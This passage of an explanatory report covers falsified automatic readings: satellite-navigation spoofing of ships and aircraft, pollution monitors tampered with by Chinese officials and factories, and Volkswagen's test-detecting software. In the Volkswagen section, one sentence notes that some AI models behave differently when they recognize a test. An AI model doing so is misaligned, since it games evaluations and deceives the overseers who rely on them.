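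The 50-kilometre figure is based on the reach of a transmitter near the ground. The radio horizon limits that reach to about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the transmitting and receiving antennas in metres. For a transmitter 10 to 100 metres up and a ship's antenna 10 to 30 metres above the water, the limit is 26 to 64 kilometres. A transmitter on an aircraft reaches farther, so the software may split the area it affects into several zones. The number of zones is therefore not a reliable count of transmitters.

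### What the search found, and how far to trust it

The software found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels, adding up to 31,328 hours. Half of the episodes lasted 40 minutes or less. The episodes formed 31 persistent zones, and Raymaker's team judged that at least 22 of these show strong evidence of spoofing. In the Black Sea, ships appeared to sail in near-perfect circles, sometimes for days. Off Gaza, dozens of ships appeared to be at Queen Alia International Airport in Jordan, in bursts that coincided with heavy fighting. The typical zone contained ships under 30 different flags, so it is unlikely that their operators had all agreed to falsify their positions.

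Of the 22 zones, 13 match outside reports, and the team describes the other nine as new. It applies both labels loosely. A zone could count as a match if someone had documented spoofing in the same region years before, which is how the six East Asian zones qualified. Five of the nine "new" zones are in the North Sea and the Baltic, and one of those is centred on the coast of Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier field measurements of interference there. The evidence for the remaining nine of the 31 zones, many of which lie on Chinese and Russian rivers, is only suggestive.

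To see how often the method wrongly flags ships, the team ran it on 22 of the world's busiest ports, none with reported spoofing. At the median port, it flagged fewer than one ship in a thousand. The worst result was at Hamburg, where it flagged 11 of 1,373 ships because several were using the same identity number. This suggests that crowded water causes few false alarms, although Hong Kong, where the method flagged 5 of 5,900 ships, is next to one of the spoofing zones the team grades as corroborated.

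The team could not measure its rates of false alarms and missed cases, because no list exists of the ships that received false signals in those weeks. It did test whether the results depended on its choice of limits. Setting the 5-kilometre limit anywhere between 2 and 10 kilometres changed the number of episodes by about a third, but all 31 zones still appeared. Raising the 70 percent rule to 90 percent left only 17 zones, and most of the zones that dropped out had few ships.

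Raymaker's team describes its figures as a lower bound. The method misses any displacement under 5 kilometres, any episode shorter than half an hour, any window in which fewer than 70 percent of the points are anomalous, and any interference that affects only one ship. It would therefore miss a careful spoofer who draws ships slowly off course. The team also counted every ship in a zone with even one anomalous point, which raises the number of affected ships from 902 to 2,297 in the Black Sea and from 7 to 403 around the Canary Islands. The true figures may lie between these counts, but the higher counts include ordinary data errors, and the lower ones are a minimum only if the anomalies in these zones really come from spoofing.

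### Two ships are not always enough

SeaSpoofFinder, which Winkel and colleagues built, reads AIS reports from shore stations, and its published results cover mid-December 2025 to mid-February 2026. It needs only one impossible jump in a ship's reported position, provided that at least two ships jump from the same area, typically within 10 kilometres of each other, to almost the same point, typically within 10 metres. The idea is sound because two receivers that accept the same counterfeit signal should compute nearly the same position.

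The tool often works. Around Haifa, it found ships' reported positions jumping to a spot near Queen Alia airport. Raymaker's team had seen the same thing a year earlier, using different data and a different method. The tool also found circular patterns near Kaliningrad and Novorossiysk, and it detected a two-day episode in Moscow in December 2025, apparently using data from boats on the river.

But it also raised many alerts around Amsterdam, which seemed to repeat daily. Some ships there briefly appeared as far away as Africa before their tracks continued normally. Winkel and colleagues trace part of the problem to "back-to-port" jumps, a data fault in which a ship's position jumps back to the harbour it left. If two ships have left the same harbour, the fault places both there, and the two-ship rule flags this as spoofing. They call all their detections "potential" and advise users to review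 them by hand.

The Georgia Tech rule would dismiss most of these alerts, since a few stray jumps cannot fill 70 percent of half an hour. It would also dismiss ten minutes of genuine spoofing. The more serious error depends on the use. A harbour pilot wants to know about ten minutes of false positions, while someone publishing a map of spoofing should wait for more evidence.

SeaSpoofFinder is the more cautious of the two in one respect, because it discards jumps that run almost exactly north–south or east–west, which an error in a single coordinate would also produce. On 31 December 2024, almost 200 ships in and around the Gulf of Mexico appeared to make such jumps at the same time, across thousands of kilometres. Raymaker's team counts this as newly identified spoofing. The team found the same jumps in public data from NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, which makes a fault in Spire's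 processing less likely. But it cites no outside report of interference that day, so the case for spoofing is much weaker here than in the Black Sea.

### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

On 10 May 2025 the MSC Antonia, a 304-metre container ship sailing from Sudan to Jeddah, ran aground near the Eliza Shoals in the Red Sea. Its reported position had jumped hundreds of miles to the south and begun moving in a new direction. Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025) reports that the ship's AIS position was at one point some 80 kilometres inland. Raymaker writes that the jumps disoriented the crew. Salvage took more than five weeks.

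Two ship-tracking companies, Windward and Pole Star Global, blamed interference within days. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) quotes Pole Star's Steve Bomgardner, who calls it "GPS jamming" but describes fake signals that the receiver took for genuine ones, which is spoofing. The press and the industry often use the two words interchangeably, so a report of "jamming" could mean either.

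The tracking data leaves little doubt that the ship's receiver was computing false positions, but the claim that these caused the grounding is an inference. Shipwreck Log's *MSC Antonia* noted at the time that an investigation was under way and that the owner had made no comment. A jump of hundreds of miles is hard to overlook. An officer who distrusts GPS can still navigate by radar, depth sounder and sight, but AIS data cannot show whether or how the officers used them.

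Raymaker's team then searched its older data for the same place. On 21 January 2025, more than three months before the grounding, the reported position of a bulk carrier, the Charmous, had jumped onto an artificial straight line running out from Port Sudan. The reported positions of at least 11 other ships within 50 kilometres did the same at overlapping times. The latitudes of these false lines matched those of the MSC Antonia's to the fifth decimal place, or about a metre. Such a close match is very unlikely to be chance, so someone was probably running the same equipment with the same settings both times.

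Schuler's article, written five days after the grounding, had already cited a Windward report that interference affected more than 180 vessels in the first quarter of 2025, with the waters near Sudan as a major hotspot, so the team is not quite right to call the earlier activity undocumented. The match in latitude is new, though, and it links the January positions to the May accident. MSCIO, the European Union's naval information centre for the region, reported in its *Weekly Report* (2025) that the interference was continuing on 22 May. The deception therefore lasted at least four months, perhaps with breaks. The false data arrived over the air, so the ships' owners could not control it even though they controlled the receivers. Nobody has publicly identified the transmitter.

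### Hormuz, Long Beach and Point Reyes

Interference in the Strait of Hormuz began before the current war. *Suspected Spoofing in the Strait of Hormuz* (UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, 2021) mentions ships with suspicious navigation problems, and in June 2025 a marine insurer warned its members of both jamming and spoofing there (Forbes-Gearey, *Safety Alert Persian Gulf and GPS Spoofing*). Raymaker's team found a persistent interference zone in the winter of 2024–25 and presents it as a sign that monitoring could have given early warning. However, the coordinates the team lists for the zone's centre are near Abu Dhabi, more than 200 kilometres from the strait.

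Interference with satellite navigation grew enormously after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, affecting thousands of vessels within two weeks. Scientific American describes supertankers that seemed to circle over dry land. Circles shared by many unrelated ships are a mark of spoofing, so spoofing is well established here, along with jamming. Humphreys is "quite certain" that Iran is responsible, but this is an expert's judgement, not a published proof. He suspects that the circles are merely the default setting of cheap spoofing devices.

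He also points out that a captain's own false position is the smaller problem. An experienced crew knows something is wrong when the chart shows the ship on land, and can steer by radar and landmarks. The larger problem is that the AIS positions of all the other ships on the screen are just as false. In normal times, 130 to 150 vessels a day pass through a strait 21 miles wide at its narrowest, and many need kilometres to stop or turn.

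Later reports are harder to compare. In August the *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026) from UKMTO, the British navy's reporting centre for merchant ships, put interference reports below their March peak. But traffic through the strait was then about 90 percent below its pre-war level, so there were also far fewer ships to send reports. In November Harding's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026) put the number of affected ships at up to 1,000 a day. That is far more than were passing through the strait, so it presumably includes ships elsewhere in the Gulf.

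The GPS interference off California probably had a friendly source. Between 11 p.m. and midnight on 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching the Port of Long Beach radioed the traffic service that they had lost GPS. Aircraft over the Channel Islands had similar trouble, and fixed reference stations on land recorded abnormal signal strengths. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) notes that one container ship's reported speed briefly passed 100 knots and that another vessel's AIS signal disappeared for nearly an hour. All the ships reached port safely.

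Three kinds of receiver, with different owners, failed in the same hour, which shows that something disturbed the signals. Six days later, the local harbour safety committee recorded that officials had identified a GPS test as the likely cause. Haley and Goward name a scheduled military test at the Point Mugu sea range as the best candidate. It is unclear whether the test involved counterfeit signals. Haley and Goward call the jumps consistent with spoofing, but a receiver losing its signal can also produce erratic positions. The Georgia Tech method would probably have missed the event, because the largest jumps lasted only minutes.

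The circling tracks at Point Reyes, north of San Francisco, may not involve false signals. In *AIS ship tracking data shows false vessel tracks circling above Point Reyes*, Bjorn Bergman found ships whose AIS broadcasts showed them circling this headland while they were thousands of miles away. One was the Princess Janice, a crew boat serving oil installations off Nigeria. For two weeks in June 2019, its transponder placed it over California and later Utah. Bergman estimated the boat's real location from the positions of the satellites that picked up its messages. A satellite receives AIS only from an area about 5,000 kilometres across, and these areas all overlapped on the central Nigerian coast.

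That proves the positions were false but doesn't explain why. Bergman knew of similar rings on the Chinese coast, where he could establish the cause because the public map of the fitness app Strava showed the same rings. Runners' watches and ships' transponders share only the satellite signal, so someone must have been disturbing it. He had no such second source for Point Reyes. A few of the ships were in areas with known GPS interference, but he found no nearby ships with the same displacement, and other affected ships were in seemingly random places. This evidence doesn't establish spoofing or jamming, and he left open the possibility that the ships' AIS equipment had simply malfunctioned.

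### Aircraft

Aircraft broadcast their positions through ADS-B, the aviation counterpart of AIS, and they also get those positions from satellite navigation. Each message includes a rating from 0 to 11 for how far the position can be trusted. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA (2026), looks for several aircraft in the same region whose rating drops below about 7 after a long stretch of good signal, which suggests jamming. It also looks for impossible speeds between successive positions, as a sign of spoofing. Its list of 25 November 2026 includes 43 flight information regions (the blocks into which authorities divide airspace) affected in the previous seven days, with Ankara first. The list marks spoofing in six: the Emirates, Yangon, Lahore, Jeddah, Sofia and Bangkok.

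IATA, the airlines' association, published the longest series in *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026). It uses data that aircraft record automatically.

| Year | GPS signal losses per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 |
| 2022 | 30.9 |
| 2023 | 39.9 |
| 2024 | 56.1 |
| 2025 (provisional) | 57.1 |

The rate of signal loss doubled in four years but rose very little in the last year. This rate is a better measure of jamming than of spoofing, because spoofing may not cause any loss of signal.

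The available figures on spoofing come mostly from pilots' reports. According to AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*, reported spoofing rose 193 percent compared with 2023, while reported jamming rose 67 percent. EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, according to Aviation Week figures cited in RNTF's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026). The RNTF article also gives an estimate that the true number is 50 times higher. A presentation at a workshop of the UN's aviation agency, ICAO (2026), says pilots report between 2.6 and 8.1 percent of incidents, which would make the true number 12 to 38 times the reported one. EASA still wants airlines to report every case of spoofing, but it now tells them they need not report jamming that had no effect on safety, which will make jamming reports even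 less useful for following trends.

A false position causes errors in other cockpit systems. Clocks and maps become wrong, and the terrain warning to pull up can sound when there is no hazard or fail to sound when there is one. These effects can outlast the false signal. ICAO's presentation describes 397 transatlantic flights that had encountered spoofing over the Black Sea. About three quarters broadcast good positions again after leaving the area, but roughly a tenth were still sending the lowest possible position rating when they reached the ocean, where controllers have no ground radar as a backup.

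### What authentication and other remedies cover

Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, has offered civilian users free authentication since July 2025. Each satellite uses a secret key to compute a short code, adds the code to its navigation data, and releases the key a little later. The receiver stores the code until the key arrives, checks that the key belongs to a series that Galileo's operators have signed, and then recomputes the code to see whether it matches. A spoofer cannot produce the right code before the key is released, and by then it is too late to use the key.

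This kind of authentication proves who wrote the data, but not when the signal should have arrived, and a receiver computes its position from arrival times. In the NIST glossary's terms, it protects against data spoofing and only partly against measurement spoofing. An attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay, and the codes will still be valid. Authentication also doesn't protect against jamming, or against a crew that alters the reported position after the receiver has computed it.

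Humphreys says that marine receivers are perhaps 15 years out of date and that some pick up only the American GPS, on one frequency. Receivers that use several satellite systems and frequencies give a spoofer more signals to imitate, but IATA cautions that they cost more and that how well they resist interference across the whole frequency range still needs to be evaluated. Directional antennas exploit the spoofer's main weakness, which is that its signals come from one place on the ground, while real satellites are spread across the sky. Some newer ships and aircraft have such equipment, but refitting whole fleets is slow and expensive.

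Other remedies avoid navigation satellites altogether. Zak Kassas of Ohio State University navigates by radio signals meant for other purposes, such as those from mobile-phone masts and Starlink satellites. In a US military exercise in the Mojave Desert, his group's vehicle used only phone masts to travel nearly five kilometres under deliberate GPS jamming, with an error of a couple of metres. Far out at sea there are no masts, but Starlink signals are still available. Another system, eLoran, uses powerful transmitters on land. The British government wants the International Maritime Organization to approve it as a source for ships' electronic charts, according to *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) from RNTF, a foundation that campaigns for backups to GPS.

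After the MSC Antonia ran aground, the EU's naval mission in the Red Sea advised crews to consider traditional, non-electronic ways of fixing their position (EUNAVFOR Aspides, *Informational Message to the Shipping Industry*, 2025). False satellite signals can't affect radar or landmarks, which work near the coast, where a navigational error is most dangerous. But mariners told Raymaker and her colleagues that many ships no longer carry paper charts and that crews rarely practise navigating by the stars. A crew could also use a tablet with a better GPS chip, which might outperform the ship's receiver, but Humphreys warns that the insurer would probably not pay if the crew relied on unapproved equipment before a collision.

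Aviation has kept more of its older equipment. EASA asks air navigation service providers to keep their ground-based radio beacons and landing systems working, and asks airlines to train crews for both jamming and spoofing. These measures limit the damage but don't stop the transmitters. IATA names armed forces as the most significant source of deliberate interference with civil aviation. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union prohibits harmful interference with satellite navigation, but it allows militaries to jam or spoof when they see a tactical need, as long as they limit the harm to others as far as possible.

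## How have polluters and officials falsified automatic pollution readings?

Unlike a ship's crew, who normally want their GPS receiver to be right, factory managers and officials may want a pollution monitor to read low, because a high reading can halt a factory's production or prevent an official's promotion.

China's central government gave local officials targets for cleaner air but left them in charge of measuring it. Staff at local environmental bureaus sent the readings to Beijing, where nobody validated them, so they could leave out the dirtiest hours or report a lower number. In 2012 the government began connecting the monitoring stations to a national network that sends readings to Beijing and the public every hour. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used that change to estimate how much the earlier reports had understated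 pollution.

### The day the stations went online

The study covers 654 stations in 123 cities and focuses on PM10, airborne particles no more than 10 micrometres across. The new network brought new instruments for some other pollutants, but the stations kept measuring PM10 with the same equipment and method. If reported PM10 jumped on the day a city went online, either the air became dirtier that day or the earlier reports had been too low.

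To measure the jump, Greenstone and colleagues line up all the stations by the number of days before or after their own switch-over. They then fit a separate trend on each side of that day:

reported PM10 = *b* × (0 before the switch, 1 after) + trend + weather, season and station

The number *b* is the gap between the two trends on the day of the switch. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The design is strong because most things that affect air quality, such as factory output or the number of cars, don't change abruptly on a single day, and the cities did not all switch on the same day.

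The gap was about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, against an average of 99.5 after the switch. Greenstone and colleagues call this a 35 percent increase, but they calculate it as a share of the later average, so it means roughly a third of the pollution had been missing from the reports. For a second, lower estimate, the team trained a neural network to predict PM10 from satellite and weather data after automation, then applied it to the earlier period. The corrected average was 29 percent above the reported one, which would mean a little under a quarter of the pollution had been missing.

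Satellite data help to rule out a real change in the air. Two NASA satellites measure how much the particles in the whole column of air block sunlight, and that measure did not jump at the switch-over. Neither did the readings that US consulates published in five Chinese cities. Some cities might have hidden earlier underreporting by going online as seasonal pollution was falling. The jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that switched exactly on the government's deadline. The new system also required 20 hours of data for a valid daily average, up from 12, but the team found that this stricter rule could not account for the jump.

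The readings for other pollutants are also consistent with cheating. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 percent, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. PM10 determined the index by which the central government judged cities more than 90 percent of the time, so officials had little to gain from understating the other two.

The size of the jump varied widely between cities. Of the 74 cities with enough data for a separate estimate, 33 showed a statistically significant increase, whereas chance alone would produce about two such results. The estimated jump exceeded 75 micrograms in 12 cities. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to have larger jumps.

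This is strong evidence that many cities underreported, but it does not identify the people responsible or their methods. Regulators told the team that the typical methods were selective reporting and deliberate misreporting. Both corrupt the record after the instrument has produced a correct reading. Automation made both much harder, but it did not prevent tampering with the air before it entered the instrument.

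### Cotton in Xi'an

Xi'an, in Shaanxi province, had 13 state-controlled air-monitoring stations. The environment ministry paid a company from Wuhan to maintain the one in Chang'an district, and the rules forbade unauthorized entry. On 4 February 2016 the station moved to the roof of a university building. Li Sen, who headed the district's air-monitoring unit, used the move to get a key and memorize the password to the monitors, according to a summary of the court's judgment on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law.

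Li and his subordinates then let themselves in and stuffed cotton into the samplers, which obstructed the airflow. According to Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018), Li testified that He Limin, the director of the district's environmental bureau, had ordered staff "to do whatever it takes to push down pollution readings". Li also said he had sent He Limin a photograph of a sampling device and explained how to tamper with it. He Limin argued at the trial that merely acquiescing was not a crime.

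The national monitoring centre in Beijing noticed unusually low figures during an audit on 5 March. The court compared the station's PM10 readings with those of its neighbours:

| Time | Chang'an station | Nearby stations, average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 March, 7 to 10 p.m. | fell from 361 to 213 | rose from 316 to 361 |
| 6 March, 4 to 5 p.m. | rose from 188 to 426 | fell from 318 to 310 |
| 6 March, 5 to 7 p.m. | fell from 426 to 309 | fell from 310 to 304 |

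Smog spreads across a whole city, so one station's particle reading should not fall 41 percent in three hours while the air around it gets dirtier, or more than double in an hour when nothing changes nearby. By 7 p.m. on 6 March the station's reading was again close to those of nearby stations, perhaps because someone had removed the cotton.

On Li's instructions, two of the subordinates deleted surveillance video on 7 and 9 March. This was too late to help them, because the station had already sent its hourly readings to the centre in Beijing. Investigators also found ten cotton face masks in Li's office, five of them cut into pieces.

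The accounts disagree on some details. InforMEA's summary dates the break-ins from March to June 2016, but it also lists abnormal readings from 18 February and an audit in early March, so "June" is almost certainly a mistake. Caixin, working from the court papers, dates the tampering from 5 February to 6 March. It reports 28 incidents, but its breakdown adds up to only 24 (12 by Li and 12 by three subordinates). Caixin's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017) adds that the group used the password to alter data on the computers, whereas the court's reasoning, as InforMEA summarizes it, is based on the cotton.

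In June 2017 the court sentenced five people in the Chang'an case to between 15 and 22 months in prison. Many reports give a total of seven, which includes two officials from another district, Yanliang. Zhang Feng, who oversaw the monitoring stations there, had independently used the same trick. He carried two sampling devices out of view of the security cameras and put cotton balls in them. Two days later his station reported about 15 micrograms of PM2.5, the finer particles, while others in the district reported more than four times as much.

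The court convicted the Chang'an group of disrupting a computer information system. It reasoned that the samplers were part of an automatic system and that blocking them with cotton made the system malfunction. It also found the consequences severe, because the ministry had already used the false figures to rank 74 cities and reported the rankings to China's cabinet.

In Xi'an, the ministry controlled the sensor, but local officials could reach its inlet. The deception lasted about a month. Digital signatures would not have prevented it, because the officials altered the air before the sensor measured it.

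Prison sentences did not end the practice. In January 2018 the ministry announced further cases in Jiangxi and Henan provinces. Caixin's *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data* (2018) reports that a water-truck driver in Xinyu, Jiangxi, lost his job, while the officials responsible for the area received warnings and demerit points. The ministry did not disclose when the cases occurred or how much the readings changed, and it conceded that officials who interfered with stations faced too little effective punishment.

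### A year of interference in Linfen

Linfen, a city in the coal province of Shanxi, had much worse air. In January 2017 its sulphur dioxide level exceeded 1,000 micrograms per cubic metre four times, and the ministry summoned the city government. Two months later Zhang Wenqing, the head of the environmental bureau, told an official to find ways to "beautify" the data. China Daily's *City told to correct problems of false air data* reports that the people who tampered with the data were promised 3,000 yuan a month, about $460, and received masks, hats, helmets and gloves to hide their identities, evidently from cameras.

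The tampering in Linfen ran from April 2017 to March 2018 and covered six stations. It continued for nine months after the Xi'an verdicts, so the imprisonment of seven officials there did not deter officials in Linfen. *China to get tough with environmental data manipulation* (Zou, 2018) recounts that it ended after the national monitoring centre told the ministry about abnormal data from the city and the ministry sent inspectors.

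That article gives the police count as more than 100 incidents, while Shine's *North China city criticized for environmental offenses* gives the ministry's count as nearly 100. These are probably the same count rounded differently, or the police and the ministry may have defined an incident differently. Either figure works out to about two incidents a week across six stations, which looks more like tampering on bad days than continuous falsification. The reports of the sentences agree once prison and detention terms are counted separately. Sixteen people were convicted in May 2018. Five of them, including Zhang, received prison terms of six months to two years, and the other 11 received four to six months in a detention house.

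The published accounts do not explain why the tampering lasted about a year in Linfen but only a month in Chang'an. Linfen's may have been harder to spot because tampering at six stations in one city leaves fewer accurate readings nearby for comparison, whereas a single blocked station stands out from its neighbours. Linfen also had a reason to interfere only occasionally, which would have left most of the record looking normal. In the first half of 2018, mostly after the tampering had stopped, Linfen ranked last for air quality among 169 cities.

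### Factories that run their own monitors

A factory that monitors its own chimney or drain has easier access to the equipment than the officials in Xi'an, who needed a stolen key. The factory already has a key, and it also pays the contractor who maintains the equipment.

During heavy smog in March 2021, the authorities ordered Tangshan Songting Iron & Steel, a mill in the steelmaking city of Tangshan near Beijing, to halt production. Prosecutors alleged that the mill kept operating and manipulated its monitoring devices to hide this. According to Caixin's *Steel Company Employees Indicted for Falsifying Emissions Data* (2021), the indictment described mill staff unplugging the tubes that carried gas to the monitors. Employees of the outside company that had maintained the devices since 2016 discovered the tampering, but helped the mill evade the authorities instead of reporting it. One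 of them, surnamed Zhao, asked for a monthly fee for his silence, and the mill paid him 200,000 yuan in January and February.

The scheme went back at least to December 2020, when Zhao first asked a colleague to falsify data. It lasted until March 2021, when inspectors visited the mill and saw that it was producing, so they did not need to analyse its data. Thirteen people, including three who had worked for the contractor, went on trial in October 2021.

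In January 2022, 47 officials from four Tangshan mills, including Songting, received prison sentences of six to 18 months for interfering with monitoring devices in March 2021. *China jails almost 50 steel executives for faking emissions data*, a report of the city government's announcement, adds that Songting and one other company were fined between 4 million and 7 million yuan. The word "executives" in the headline probably overstates their rank, since the article refers only to company officials. Sixth Tone's *12 Arrested in Hebei for Fabricating Emission Data* reported at the time of the arrests that the city's environmental bureau had also accused a monitoring contractor of taking part at a third mill, Jinma Steel.

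Wastewater readings can be falsified in a similar way, because an automatic analyser tests whatever liquid reaches it. In April 2021, a random inspection of a company in Shaoguan, Guangdong province, found that it had changed how samples entered its analysers so that they tested diluted wastewater. Inspectors caught the fraud by taking their own sample of the undiluted wastewater from a point the company had not prepared. It contained 63.3 milligrams of ammonia nitrogen per litre, 6.9 times the limit, according to Enviliance's *China's MEE announces violations on false reporting of automated monitoring data*. A court sentenced the company's representative to six months in prison and a fine of 7,000 yuan.

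Neglect can be hard to tell from fraud, as in a 2025 case at a steel plant in Datong, Shanxi. On 20 June, inspectors held a portable sampler in the plant's exhaust and measured 77.77 milligrams of dust per cubic metre, while the plant's own monitor showed 4. The monitor shines a laser through the exhaust, but the laser was not lit, and the system displayed no fault. Poor maintenance or sabotage could equally explain this. The Datong environmental bureau's penalty decision (2025) describes it as a failed light source.

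According to the same decision, each time the plant started up its sintering machine, which bakes ore for the furnace, it failed to start the pollution controls as required. It then marked the equipment as out of service, which hid the excessive readings and would be difficult to do by accident. During one such start-up, on 4 June, sulphur dioxide exceeded 1,316 milligrams per cubic metre. The monitor recorded the pollution correctly, but the label attached to the data was false. An automatic check that skips periods marked "out of service" would have missed the worst hours.

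### Volkswagen and the recognized test

Volkswagen deceived American regulators without tampering with their instruments. In the official laboratory test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds while analysers measure its exhaust. From the 2009 model year onwards, software in the company's diesel cars detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the length of the drive, and then ran the exhaust treatment at full effect. On the road, the software ran the treatment much less, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides.

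Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by putting portable analysers in the back of the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. They reported in 2014 that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit of 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Both cars had met the limit in a laboratory run by California's air regulator. A BMW tested alongside them was generally at or below the limit on the road, so neither the portable equipment nor real traffic could explain why the Volkswagens exceeded it by so much.

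Those figures did not prove intent, since a badly designed exhaust system might also fail on the road. Regulators questioned Volkswagen for more than a year before it admitted to using the software. In September 2015, about seven years after the deception began, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation alleging emissions of up to 40 times the limit.

The false impression arose at the first link of the chain, the event being measured. The laboratory's number was correct for that car on that day, but regulators wrongly assumed that the car would behave the same way elsewhere. More accurate laboratory instruments would only have measured the misleading performance more precisely. Measuring the same car under conditions that its software did not recognize as a test revealed the difference. Some AI models also behave differently when they recognize a test.

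On 26 May 2025, a court in Braunschweig, Germany, found four former Volkswagen managers guilty of fraud (Connor, 2025, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*). Two received prison sentences. The other two, a former head of development and a department head for diesel emissions control, received suspended sentences of 15 and 22 months. Daily Sabah reported that the judgment was not yet final and that proceedings against 31 other defendants were still open. The court had separated the case of the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, because of his health. Value the Markets' *German court convicts 4 ex-Volkswagen managers of fraud in emissions scandal* puts the cost to the company at more than 33 billion euros in fines and compensation.

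The last criminal trial in Braunschweig over the VW diesel scandal has begun, more than eleven years after the scandal broke, according to LKZ's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* (2026). Brahmann (2026) writes in *VW-Dieselskandal* that it remains unclear who was responsible.

Courts have also questioned the validity of Volkswagen's settlements with its former leaders. In 2021 Winterkorn agreed to pay the company 11.2 million euros, and Rupert Stadler, the former head of its Audi division, agreed to pay 4.1 million. Insurance Journal's *Volkswagen Loses Top Court Case Over Diesel Deal With Ex-CEO* (2025) reports that Germany's highest civil court ruled in September 2025 that the shareholders' approval might be void because Volkswagen had not let them ask about the two men's assets. According to ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026), a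 court in Celle declared the Stadler settlement invalid in October 2026.

A car's emissions can differ between the laboratory and the road even when its manufacturer has not cheated. Jervis reports in *Carmakers win Dieselgate 2.0* that in July 2026 the High Court in London, ruling on drivers' claims against several carmakers, found no evidence of cheat devices apart from a couple of small exceptions.

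### Cleaner air on monitored days

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognize a test. Where the overseer publishes its schedule, a calendar is enough.

Under the US Clean Air Act, many particle monitors collect a sample for 24 hours once every six days, on dates that the EPA announces in advance. To test whether the air was as clean on the other five days, the economist Eric Zou used satellite measurements of particles over the areas around the monitors, in a study that the *American Economic Review* published in 2021. Because a six-day cycle moves through the days of the week, the monitored days include as many Mondays as Sundays over time, and weekly patterns in traffic and industry cancel out of the comparison.

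Zou found about 1.6 percent less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. The gap was concentrated in periods of high pollution, when a county was most likely to break the federal standard. Local governments were also more likely to issue air-quality warnings, which ask residents and businesses to cut emissions, on monitored days.

An average difference of 1.6 percent is far smaller than the third of all PM10 that seems to have been missing from Chinese reports, and it need not involve anything illegal. A warning issued on a monitored day does make the air cleaner, and the instrument then measures that air correctly. This is strictly falsification only if someone times the reduction to mislead the regulator, and satellite averages cannot show intent. But the record is still misleading, as it was with the freezer cooled in time for its hourly sample, because its average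 understates the pollution people breathe.

Daily or continuous monitoring would remove the gap between monitored and unmonitored days. Sampling on random, unannounced days would be cheaper, and local governments could not plan around it, though they could still respond to pollution itself.

### China's new rules

China has rewritten its law, evidently with many of these methods in mind. The State Council's *Regulation on Ecological Environment Monitoring* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, forbids local officials to falsify public monitoring data, to instruct others to do so, to hint that they should, or to retaliate against people who refuse. The ban on hinting matters because in both Xi'an and Linfen the bureau chief had asked for lower numbers and left the method to others.

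The regulation specifically forbids companies from altering original records, swapping samples, moving the sampling point without permission, interfering with the air or water around it, changing an instrument's settings and falsely marking equipment as out of service, among other acts. A company that falsifies its data faces a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, and each manager responsible faces a fine of 50,000 to 200,000 yuan. A monitoring contractor can be fined up to 2 million yuan and barred from the business. Staff convicted of a crime face a lifetime ban.

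The regulation also requires companies to install video cameras at their main monitoring points and connect them to the authorities. If the authorities keep their own copy of the footage, deleting it on site, as Li's subordinates did, would achieve less. A live connection would not have caught Zhang Feng, who carried the samplers out of the camera's view, although someone watching might have noticed that they were gone.

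Criminal penalties come under a separate set of rules, which China's top court and chief prosecutors amended with effect from 30 March 2026. According to the Supreme People's Procuratorate's *SPC, SPP amend judicial interpretation on handling criminal cases of environmental pollution* (2026), the provision on falsified automatic data now explicitly covers individual staff as well as companies, and its list of pollutants now includes particulate matter, volatile organic compounds, total phosphorus and total nitrogen. In the Chinese wording of the amendment, the offence requires both tampering with the data or equipment and discharging one of the pollutants that the state requires companies to monitor automatically.

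Anyone who provides software or tools designed to cheat in vehicle emission tests now also faces prosecution under the law against intruding into computer systems. The amendment allows leniency for offenders who repair the environmental damage. A further revision took effect on 15 August, but the Supreme People's Procuratorate's *SPC, SPP amend judicial interpretations in eco-environmental field* (2026) mentions only a new preamble for these criminal rules, citing the country's new environmental code.

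### Satellites that choose where to inspect

In several of these cases, someone eventually had to visit the site, but inspectors cannot visit every factory. The monitoring regulation encourages the authorities to use remote sensing and other non-contact methods. CGTN (2026) reports plans for more satellite constellations and unmanned equipment by 2030. A factory manager can't physically tamper with a satellite, but satellites generally provide less detail than an instrument in the chimney. Their data are therefore more useful for choosing which plants to inspect than for proving that a particular reading is false.

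China's environment ministry says it carried out nearly 40 percent fewer on-site checks in 2025, while the share that found a problem rose by 10 to 25 percentage points. A ministry official credited 204,000 remote inspections for the change, according to Caixin's *China Uses Satellites and AI to Ramp Up Pollution Crackdown* (2026), which also describes the use of AI and large databases to identify suspects.

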